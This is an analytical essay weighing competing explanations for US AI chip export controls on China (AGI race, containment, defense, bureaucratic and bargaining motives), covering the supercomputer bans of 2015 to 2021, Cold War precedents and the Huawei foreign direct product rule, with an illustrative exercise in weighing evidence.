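# Why the United States restricted AI chip exports to China: the competing explanations and their evidence

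## What the chip controls do and how their motives can be judged

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the computer chips that companies use to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions are export controls, which require a seller to get a government license before sending an item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them. BIS tightened the rules repeatedly under President Biden, and has tightened some and loosened others since President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

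Observers still disagree about why the United States restricted chip exports to China. Some attribute the controls to a race to build AI that matches or outdoes people. Others see an attempt to hold back China's economy, an old defense policy applied to new hardware, or a set of rules that grew as agencies patched earlier ones. The explanation affects how one judges the results. If the aim was to keep Chinese weapons designers away from the best supercomputers, the controls could succeed even while Chinese chatbots flourished, but flourishing Chinese models would count heavily against the controls if the aim was to win a race to transformative AI.

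### Why the chips matter and how a US license rule reaches Taiwan

An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how developers set the weights, a process called training. They feed large amounts of data into the model, and an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. Much of the arithmetic consists of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than a general-purpose processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw images for video games, work this way.

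A large model needs far more than one GPU, so developers link thousands of them into clusters, where the speed of the links and memory matters as well as raw arithmetic. This processing power is usually called compute. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern described by scaling laws, so leading developers have raised the compute behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. This makes chips an attractive target for export controls, because the hardware for a data center has to be physically shipped, while data and published methods cross borders over the internet.

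Few companies can supply that hardware. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips. Nvidia alone had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate cited in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper attributes much of that dominance to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which customers find very costly to leave. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, lists companies at other stages of production: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for design software; ASML of the Netherlands and several American and Japanese firms for chipmaking machines; and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

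Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, mostly in Taiwan. A finished chip can therefore go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese data center without entering the United States, and an ordinary export rule would miss it. BIS controls such sales through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It had used such a rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the 2022 version covers a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain US technology or software, or if the plant or a major part of it was produced with such technology.

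According to CSIS, every advanced chip factory in the world meets that description. So a chip above the performance threshold falls under US law wherever it is made, and anyone shipping it to China needs a BIS license. BIS reviews most of those applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant gives strong reasons to approve. A factory that shipped without a license would risk its supply of American machines, which it cannot replace. The same restrictions apply when a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and hires a foreign factory to make it.

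### The main steps since 2022

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, covers the steps up to September 2025. Most of the rest comes from BIS documents and an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

- October 7, 2022: BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China.
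- October 17, 2023: BIS redraws the chip thresholds to catch models that Nvidia had built for China, and covers more countries.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and puts 140 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that cannot receive specified US items without a license.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
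- Spring 2025: BIS requires a license for the H20, Nvidia's newer and weaker chip for China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales on terms that give the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- January 15, 2026: BIS moves the more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
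- May 31, 2026: BIS tells exporters that Chinese-headquartered firms need licensed chips even outside China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: A new rule takes effect on data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and most of the AI Diffusion Rule formally ends.

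### Four explanations and a later rival

According to the AGI account, officials wanted to keep China from reaching transformative AI first. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across almost all cognitive tasks. Being first might matter enormously because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI, and which could compound a leader's advantage. Commentators on the AI Diffusion Rule have come close to this reading. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI* discusses "the bet on AGI", and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces the rule to the premise that scaling up training is still the key input to capability. That premise fits the AGI account but doesn't establish it, since an official who wanted better air defenses or export earnings could also believe in scaling. Chris McGuire, who helped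 develop the policy at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee that the controls were critical to keeping US leadership in AI (McGuire, 2025, in *Export Control Loopholes*). Leadership in AI is a weaker goal than reaching AGI first, though people often conflate the two.

The broader containment account is that officials wanted to hold back China's economy and technology in general. In its most quoted phrase, Allen described the October 2022 rules as a policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* draws on Allen's analysis and concludes that the rules aim to limit China's development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future. A much blunter version, in Wilkins's *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (2026), is that "national security" is a vague cover for protecting American economic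 dominance. The Chinese government also holds a version of this account. A difficulty for all these versions is that BIS let American companies keep selling less advanced chips to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* even lists limiting the harm to US firms' revenue as one of the policy's three rationales. Someone who favors the containment account can reply that those sales paid for the research that keeps American firms ahead.

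Supporters of the defense explanation see the controls as a continuation of past policy. The United States has tried for decades to preserve a military edge through technology, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that it has long used export controls to limit the spread of advanced chips. BIS presents the current controls in the same terms. But the defense explanation also has to account for why the policy became stricter. Under the earlier "n minus 2" policy, Washington let China buy chip technology about two generations old. In September 2022 the national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, called instead for as large a lead as possible. Allen offers a defense reason for the change. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its armed forces access to commercial technology, and earlier attempts to block only military buyers had failed because shell companies bought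 the chips for them. If military and commercial buyers can't be told apart, stopping military use requires stopping commercial sales too.

The bureaucratic account puts less weight on strategy and traces the controls to the legal tools available, bargaining among agencies and successive repairs to the rules. It is more an inference from the documentary record than a position that a particular group defends. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the Government Accountability Office that their work on the first rule, in 2022, drew on public comments from 2018 and on material that the National Security Council sent in January 2022. Six other departments reviewed the drafts. In 2023 BIS answered 43 public comments and fixed parts of the rule that had not worked. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement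 of the November 2026 rule, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though agencies seldom say publicly that someone else wrote their regulations. A messy process can still serve a clear aim, and Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding in fits and starts within a larger effort to limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

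A fifth explanation, the bargaining account, treats the controls as leverage in trade talks or as a source of revenue. It applies mainly to 2025 and after. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials worry the controls are being used this way, and the sequence of events gives that worry some support. In July 2025, BIS dropped license requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. But how officials used the controls in 2025 is poor evidence of why other officials adopted them in 2022.

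### What "motive" can mean

The official purpose of the controls, as stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization (including nuclear weapons), intelligence work and surveillance.

"Motive" can mean the stated legal purpose, and the law leaves officials little choice about how to word it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it justifies its rules by national security and foreign policy. The act also treats national security broadly. As BIS noted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), Congress declared that national security requires US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. An official who cared mostly about industrial leadership could therefore truthfully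 give the same justification as one who cared mostly about missiles.

The motives of the people involved are a separate matter, and it helps to distinguish the designers, who drafted the policy, from the approvers, the senior officials and the president who authorized it. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. BIS officials say they began work on the rule that spring. If both dates are right, Biden approved the idea before BIS began writing the text, and the designers include both the White House staff who had already chosen the target and the Commerce lawyers and engineers who later defined it.

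A president may approve a policy for different reasons than the officials who designed it. Staff who want a president's approval will use the argument most likely to win it, which may not be the one that persuaded them. A busy president may approve a policy because the advisors agree on it or because it fits a general approach to China, without having any view about scaling laws. So if a designer's memo about AGI were found, it would be good evidence of that designer's motives but rather weak evidence of Biden's.

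The members of the coalition that kept the policy alive did not need to agree on the reason for it. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Biden sold the controls partly as a chance for American industry to recover its competitiveness, while the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". Officials there hoped to slow China's development of AI-driven weapons and gain time to work out rules for them. Wilkins finds support for the ban among both conservative Republicans and progressive Democrats. Of the supporters quoted, Senator Elizabeth Warren worries about chip executives putting profit before security, while Senator Chuck Schumer talks about outcompeting China. Congress may not have had a single motive.

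Even one person can have several reasons for a decision, each of them sufficient. For example, an official might believe that Nvidia's best chips would help China model nuclear explosions and would also help a Chinese company train the world's strongest AI model. Either belief alone would lead this official to support the ban. The usual test for whether a reason caused a decision is to ask whether the person would have acted the same way without it. Without one of these beliefs, the official would still have supported the ban because of the other. The test therefore suggests that each reason made no difference, though the official acted on both.

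If a policy needs the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House to agree, and each agrees for its own reason, then every reason is necessary and none is enough by itself. Proof of one motive doesn't disprove another, whether all the motives were needed or any one would have been enough. Historians can learn more from choices on which the motives would have led to different decisions, such as whether to ban a chip with no plausible military use, or whether to accept a good trade offer in exchange for lifting a ban.

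### When a document counts as evidence

Most arguments about the controls rest on quotations, and nearly every account can collect some. The useful question about a document is how likely it would be to exist if a given account were true, and how likely if a rival were true instead. It favors one account over another only if it is likelier under the first. In symbols, with E for the document and A and B for two accounts:

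(odds of A against B after seeing E) = (odds before) × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the document should not change anyone's mind, however well it fits the theory they favor.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the four accounts are competing answers to which reason mattered most to the designers. Only one can be correct, and each starts with a 25 percent chance. A researcher first finds a press release saying that the controls protect national security. The chance of such a release might be 95 percent under the AGI and bureaucratic accounts, 90 percent under containment and 98 percent under defense. Taking the release into account raises the defense account only to 26 percent and lowers containment only to 24, so the release is almost worthless as evidence.

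The researcher then finds an internal memo estimating how many chips a Chinese laboratory would need to train a model as good as the best American one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each explanation starts again at 25 percent.

| Account | Before | Invented chance of such a memo | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Containment | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Defense | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Bureaucratic | 25% | 5% | 5% |

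The memo triples the odds of the AGI account against containment, but this result depends on the guess that officials bent on containment would commission such estimates 20 percent of the time. Someone who thinks they would do so half the time should put the AGI account at 46 percent and containment at 38. The two sides then disagree about how such officials behave, and other evidence can bear on that.

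Repeated statements add evidence only to the extent that they are independent. A second, equally strong memo written independently by a different office would raise the probability of the AGI account from 60 percent to about 85 percent, while one that copied the first would leave it at 60. In much of the public record on the controls, officials and journalists repeat a few phrases from one another, so ten quotations may provide only as much evidence as two independent ones.

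Official denials that the controls were meant to contain China's economy are weak evidence. In 2022 Washington was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation it wanted, so it had good reason to deny that aim whether or not the denial was true. An admission that embarrasses the speaker is stronger evidence, because the speaker has fewer reasons to make it.

The timing of the controls is also consistent with more than one explanation. The Wire China reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production, and while China's ability to make its own chips was still limited. That urgency fits the AGI account well, but defense planners worried about supercomputers would have shared it. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (December 2022), Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf defended the timing in terms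 closer to containment, as part of a strategy to constrain China's technological ambitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2023 that it skipped the usual notice period because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, a concern that would apply whatever the controls were for.

### What each account predicts

Each prediction below assumes that one account fully explains the controls. Real policies have mixed motives, so one failed prediction does not refute an account. Repeated failures on the choices where it differs most from its rivals would be stronger evidence against it. For example, officials would have some reason to ban a fast game console chip that is hard to link into a training cluster under the containment account, but none under the AGI account. A ban on the best data center chips, by contrast, is about equally likely under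 the AGI, containment and defense accounts.

| Account | Scope | Timing | Exemptions | Willingness to trade the controls away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Chips for training large models, and the tools to make them | Before the next generation of training chips reaches China | Consumer chips and others unsuited to large clusters; none for Chinese AI companies | Very low: no trade concession makes up for losing the race |
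| Containment | Wide, spreading to any industry where China is catching up | When Chinese firms near commercial parity | Sales that keep China dependent or fund US firms | Low for tools and know-how; higher for finished goods that undercut Chinese rivals |
| Defense | Items with military uses, and buyers with military ties | After evidence of diversion or new Chinese weapons | Civilian buyers, where inspectors can verify the use | Low: security stays outside trade talks |
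| Bureaucratic | Whatever existing legal tools reach, with odd gaps | After loopholes, public comments and agency disputes | Wherever companies, allies or rival agencies push hardest | Unpredictable: it depends on which agency is winning |
| Bargaining (2025 on) | Whatever Beijing or the companies want most | In step with summits and tariff deadlines | In return for payments or concessions | High: trading is the point |

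## The supercomputer bans of 2015 to 2021 and the defense account

The United States had kept American processors from Chinese buyers on military grounds before the October 2022 rule. Between 2015 and 2021, BIS put three groups of Chinese supercomputer builders on the Entity List. These listings are the best evidence for the defense account. Officials justified them by citing weapons programs and military users, and the earliest came more than seven years before ChatGPT's release, so a race to build language models can't have been the reason for it.

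### Three rounds of listings

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem. Engineers use them to forecast the weather and to simulate how a warhead explodes or a missile heats up in flight. In early 2015 the fastest publicly known supercomputer in the world was China's Tianhe-2, with a peak speed of 54 petaflops, or 54 quadrillion operations per second. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, had built it with Intel processors. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, the plan for 2015 was to double its speed to 110 petaflops by adding more of the same chips.

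In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to supply Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese customer. Intel applied and the government denied the license, as the company confirmed in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015).

On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. According to *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American parts to build Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, both "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS would review license applications for the four institutions case by case. This was milder than the presumption of denial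 it set in the same notice for seven people and businesses that it accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a terrorist organization.

The next round, on June 24, 2019, reached the companies that supply such machines. BIS listed Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, and three businesses in which Sugon held a direct or indirect stake: Higon, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit and Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a quintillion operations per second, nearly twenty times Tianhe-2's peak. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. BIS cited only ownership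 as grounds for listing the other three. It also reported that NUDT had kept buying under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. This time BIS set a presumption of denial.

On April 8, 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the chip designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics, a chip design center in Shanghai, and the supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, again with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives a broad reason, which is support for China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs. In the US Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times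 the speed of sound. The BIS notice does not mention hypersonic missiles.

*China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021) had just described a supercomputer with Phytium chips that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium presented itself as an ordinary commercial company. An extract of the report published by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) places the test facility at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, under a major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

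The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built on these cases in its October 2022 rule, which tightened the limits on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. Sixteen of the 28 had been listed in the three supercomputer rounds, and BIS repeated the original reasons for listing them. The official text now mentioned hypersonic missiles as well as nuclear weapons.

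### Computers as a substitute for numbers

According to the defense account, the United States has relied since the late 1940s on better weapons to make up for its rivals' often larger forces. Better weapons need better computers, so Washington has tried to advance its own computing while slowing its rivals'.

During the Cold War, the United States relied largely on CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to slow the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as an informal agreement, made in 1949, whose members came to include the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Their delegates met in Paris to draw up lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. The Heritage Foundation described CoCom's standard as "strategic significance,"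 meaning that members should withhold technologies, such as supercomputers, that would make an adversary's armed forces more effective.

It is hard to say how much of a lead the controls preserved. The official who ran the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. A few years later the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology mattered more than the embargo. Still, American officials' belief that the controls were delaying the Soviets is enough to serve as evidence of motive.

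The Pentagon's "offset" strategies were meant to turn that time into better weapons. The Soviet Union had larger forces, and from 1972 the United States invested in computer-guided weapons to make up for this. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, argues that the embargo and the offset strategy reinforced each other under President Reagan. Leese cites Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, who told the former Pentagon official Leslie Gelb in 1983 that troop and weapon numbers "mean little", because military power had come to depend on technology, which in turn depended on computers. Gelb published this recollection nine years later. Around 2014 the Pentagon took up a "Third Offset", which Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, describes as a decision to widen the American lead in response to Russian and Chinese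 military gains. The first supercomputer listing came soon afterward, which fits the defense account, although BIS did not mention the strategy in the notice.

### The two-generations-behind policy

Controls loosened after the Soviet collapse. CoCom closed in 1994, and members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, could not veto one another's sales. For chipmaking equipment bound for China, American officials settled on the two-generations-behind policy. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the fullest description from the time. A generation meant one step down in the size of a chip's features, for example from 0.35 to 0.25 microns, and two generations amounted to about three or four years. Officials were trying to keep a minimum lead while accepting that China would advance.

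The policy did not appear in any regulation. A Commerce under secretary described it to GAO in March 2001 and confirmed it in January 2002. The Commerce, Defense and State departments then denied that it was a policy, though Commerce conceded in its detailed comments that it limited some exports to two generations behind.

The policy also failed to maintain the gap. By 2002 China's best factories were at most one generation behind, and GAO still put them one generation behind in its 2008 update. From fiscal 1997 to 2000, officials rejected only 0.4 percent, by value, of the license applications for chipmaking equipment. When they did refuse a license, a foreign company could make the sale instead. In 1998 Commerce stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a machine to a Chinese research institute that might have diverted it to military work, and a German company sold the institute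 equivalent equipment.

Washington relaxed its limits on finished computers too. Kot writes that under the system Commerce set up in 1996, Chinese civilian buyers could get machines of up to 7 billion theoretical operations per second without a license, while the limit for military buyers was 2 billion. In January 2002 the president raised the control threshold for countries such as China from 85 billion to 190 billion, according to GAO's August 2002 report on computers, *Export Controls*, which has the same main title as its chipmaking report.

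Some of the pressure to relax export limits came from security officials. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, wrote in a 2015 column quoted by The Register that he had argued for looser limits while running the agency. The agency depended on a healthy American computer industry, and Hayden thought that mattered more than an edge in computing speed over any particular country. So the wish for a military edge can support allowing exports as well as banning them. The defense account therefore explains the 2022 reversal only if something else had changed by then, such as the threat from China or the military value of the chips.

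Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the rule at the White House, attributes the change in policy to the threat from China. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he argued that CoCom never aimed to keep the Soviets only two generations behind. In his account, that idea took hold after the Soviet collapse, when no great rival was preparing to fight the United States, and it had to be revisited once China became such a rival. On this reading, Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" was a return to older practice.

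The Cold War record only partly supports this. In 1974, during détente, the Nixon administration raised the computer speed at which a sale to the Soviet Union needed a special license. Leese reports that, in exchange, Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union could scale down any computer that exceeded the agreed requirement. Washington also let Britain sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*. Those graded limits somewhat resemble the later ones. American policy toward China changed even more. After China entered the Korean War, it faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union did, but by the mid-1980s the United States was selling it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar to build it up as a counterweight to Moscow.

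Chhabra is still right about the date of the two-generation target for China, and Washington has generally been stricter with countries it thought it might have to fight. But the 1950s are a poor precedent for separating defense from containment. American officials then assumed that anything China gained from trade, even in civilian industry, would eventually help its military, so they denied it nearly everything. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the tradition, up to today's AI chip denials, as "technological containment", and includes Soviet economic power among CoCom's targets. Returning to Cold War practice would therefore mean returning to a policy that aimed at both defense and containment.

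### The link between a chip and a weapon

In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a former BIS official, explained what was new about the 2022 rule. By then he was a lawyer for many of the companies it affected. He agreed that Cold War controls had a larger strategic purpose, but said that after 1996 officials concentrated on items with an identifiable connection to a weapon. They asked, for instance, whether a chip could withstand radiation or whether a component worked at a frequency that military radar uses.

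In 2022 BIS extended its controls further back in the supply chain for modern weapons. Those weapons depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips. Making the chips takes specialized machines and software, and American staff to support them. BIS now required licenses at each of these steps, although Wolf said the overwhelming majority of uses for the items are commercial. He saw nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic goal, though BIS could hardly have stated one.

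The supercomputer listings became gradually less specific about how the listed buyers were linked to weapons work. In 2015 BIS named two machines and the weapons work it believed they did. By 2019 it was listing companies because of who owned them, and in 2021 it gave three possible reasons without saying which applied to which entity. The 2022 rule no longer depended on who the buyer was. Americans who support the production of advanced chips in China now need a license even if they cannot find out what the chips are for.

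Chhabra has since conceded that the best-known military justification was also the weakest. When the rule came out, the easiest argument to understand was that the chips went into computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that this was true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that 0.5 to 2 percent of the chips go directly to such work.

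Suppose weapons laboratories need 2 percent of the chips that China would otherwise buy, and a ban stops 90 percent of the supply. The remaining 10 percent is still five times what the laboratories need, and the Chinese government can supply them first. Such a ban would badly hurt companies that want tens of thousands of chips, but it might not delay warhead development at all. If weapons modeling was the main concern, a country-wide ban was a poorly targeted way to address it.

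Chhabra made the remark three years after the rule, as head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that supports export controls and expects AI to become far more powerful. Someone in that position has a reason to play down the older military argument in favor of one about AI. But the remark is more credible than another repetition of the official line, because it undercuts the public case for a rule Chhabra helped design. It is also compatible with a different defense motive, since Chhabra's larger concern was that the Chinese military would use AI itself. In that case, the chips that matter include those in civilian data centers.

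### How civilian AI could reach the Chinese military

That argument depends on military-civil fusion. China's leader Hu Jintao proposed the policy in 2007, and his successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy in 2016 and created a commission to direct it in 2017. The national AI plan of 2017 calls for technology and resources to move in both directions between the civilian and military sectors. Chhabra also saw a political reason to expect companies to cooperate, because they stopped resisting demands from the security services after Jack Ma, founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared. Those companies already sell cloud and cybersecurity services to the state, and Chhabra expects them to sell it AI as well.

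The best numbers come from procurement records. Researchers at CSET examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020, for uses including autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare and target recognition. Kot reports that private technology companies made up 60.8 percent of the 273 suppliers the researchers identified. This is good evidence that the military buys AI from private business, but weaker evidence about the chips in large data centers, because most of the private suppliers were small, specialized software and sensor companies with less than $1 million in registered capital. Companies of that size do not train the largest models, though they may build on models that others have trained.

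Military-civil fusion was also far from complete. According to official Chinese figures that Kot cites, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. The US government has sometimes struggled to show that a particular company has military ties. The Pentagon took the smartphone maker Xiaomi off its list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued, although some analysts think the Pentagon did so to avoid revealing classified intelligence in court.

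Weapons researchers have also used civilian chips that the 2022 rule would not necessarily keep from them. Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* describes work published in 2024 by a team from Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute on improving a hypersonic engine with an Nvidia Jetson TX2i. The Jetson is a small commercial module for machines such as robots and drones. Its performance is far below the threshold that BIS set for data center chips, the rule's main target.

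Fusion therefore gives officials a serious reason to distrust civilian buyers, but it does not by itself explain why they restricted the chips that train large AI models. They also had to believe that such models would matter a great deal in war. Chhabra accepts "some collateral impact" on commerce to deny these models to the PLA, and would accept more if the capabilities could prove transformative. A defense planner who reasons this way would support much the same policy as someone who worries about AGI.

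### How far the continuity goes

The defense account explains the official language of 2022 well. That language would be weak evidence on its own, because the law calls for it. But officials gave the same kind of reason in 2015, when they imposed a case-by-case license requirement on one university and three computing centers. That requirement would have done little to hold back China's economy, so officials had no major economic harm to disguise.

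It also explains the Pentagon's support. The Defense Department sits on the committee that made the supercomputer listings, and Wolf notes that the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments all have to clear a BIS rule before publication. The committee's voting rules also tend to make the Entity List grow, even when nobody has a larger plan, because a majority can add an organization but only a unanimous vote can remove one.

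The failure of the early bans gave defense officials a reason to go further. Allen reported for CSIS that NUDT, with the help of shell companies, had built new world-class supercomputers with the banned processors. Inspections were not a promising alternative, because the Chinese government decided when American officials could check how buyers were using controlled goods. By 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, and inspectors had not checked any chipmaking equipment in five years.

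Distrust of Chinese buyers is a weaker explanation for other parts of the 2022 rule. Even an American company running a data center in China could no longer buy the best AI chips, although it would presumably have been easier to monitor than a Chinese customer. A defense official might answer that the Chinese government could seize the chips, or that the company could rent them to the wrong customer, but BIS was willing to trust some foreign owners in China, since it offered case-by-case review to chip factories there with headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries.

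The United States departed furthest from its practice of the previous two decades in how it treated China's own chip industry. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, the country's leading producer of processors, began mass production of 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about five years after Intel. Under a policy of keeping China three or four years behind, that gap would have been acceptable. BIS nevertheless cut off American equipment for that production line, and Allen concluded that Washington was trying to push China's chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

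BIS did give a security reason, writing that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests because the chips could go into missiles and nuclear weapons. In a passage that Kot quotes from their defense of the rule, Wolf and Martijn Rasser described the underlying belief that the capability was a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". If any advanced Chinese chip factory is a military threat, defense requires holding back a whole industry, so the defense and containment accounts predict nearly the same rule.

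## The Huawei rule, its reuse and the bureaucratic account

The October 2022 ban relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control chips made in Taiwan. BIS had strengthened the rule in 2020, under the first Trump administration, to use it against a single company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. This history is a starting point for the argument that the controls grew more out of the workings of the bureaucracy than out of a strategy.

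### Why the first Huawei ban failed

On May 16, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List. Federal prosecutors had indicted Huawei on 13 counts, and BIS's official reason focused on the charge that the company had arranged the supply of American goods and banking services to Iran in breach of sanctions, which was unrelated to AI. After the listing, suppliers needed a license to send Huawei anything subject to US export law, and BIS would deny applications by default.

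Commerce softened the ban within days. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), a temporary license gave telecommunications operators that relied on Huawei equipment 90 days to make other arrangements. BIS kept extending it until August 2020.

The bigger problem was the phrase "subject to US export law". As BIS later explained in the Federal Register (2020), the government's journal of new rules, a foreign-made product fell under US law only if controlled American content exceeded a set share of it or if it met the foreign direct product rule as it then stood. That rule depended on the kind of US technology the maker had used, the kind of product, and its destination. BIS had written it for sensitive goods, such as items controlled for national security reasons. An ordinary phone processor could fall outside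 the rule, even if the Taiwanese factory that made it was full of American machines.

Gregory Allen told The Wire China that there was a "massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted, because Huawei's suppliers argued that goods that were never shipped from the United States were not American exports.

### Two repairs in 2020

In May 2020 BIS wrote a special version of the rule for Huawei. A foreign-made chip now needed a license if the factory used specified US technology or equipment, the chip followed a Huawei design, and the seller knew it was going to Huawei. The kind of product and the country receiving it no longer mattered. Even American testing equipment could bring a factory under the rule if the factory needed it to make the chip to specification. Chips already in production on May 15 could still ship until mid-September.

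The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* describes this change as narrow and strategic. Because the rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, Huawei had an obvious way around it, which was to buy chips designed by others. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained in Fox Business' *Trump administration limiting Huawei access to chips* that the company was "going through third parties".

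The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route on August 17, three months after the first fix. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applied the rule to any item made with the specified technology if Huawei was a party to the deal, or if the item would go into something Huawei made or bought. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) pointed out that it no longer mattered who had designed the chip. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) stated a modest aim, which was to restrict foreign-made chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips".

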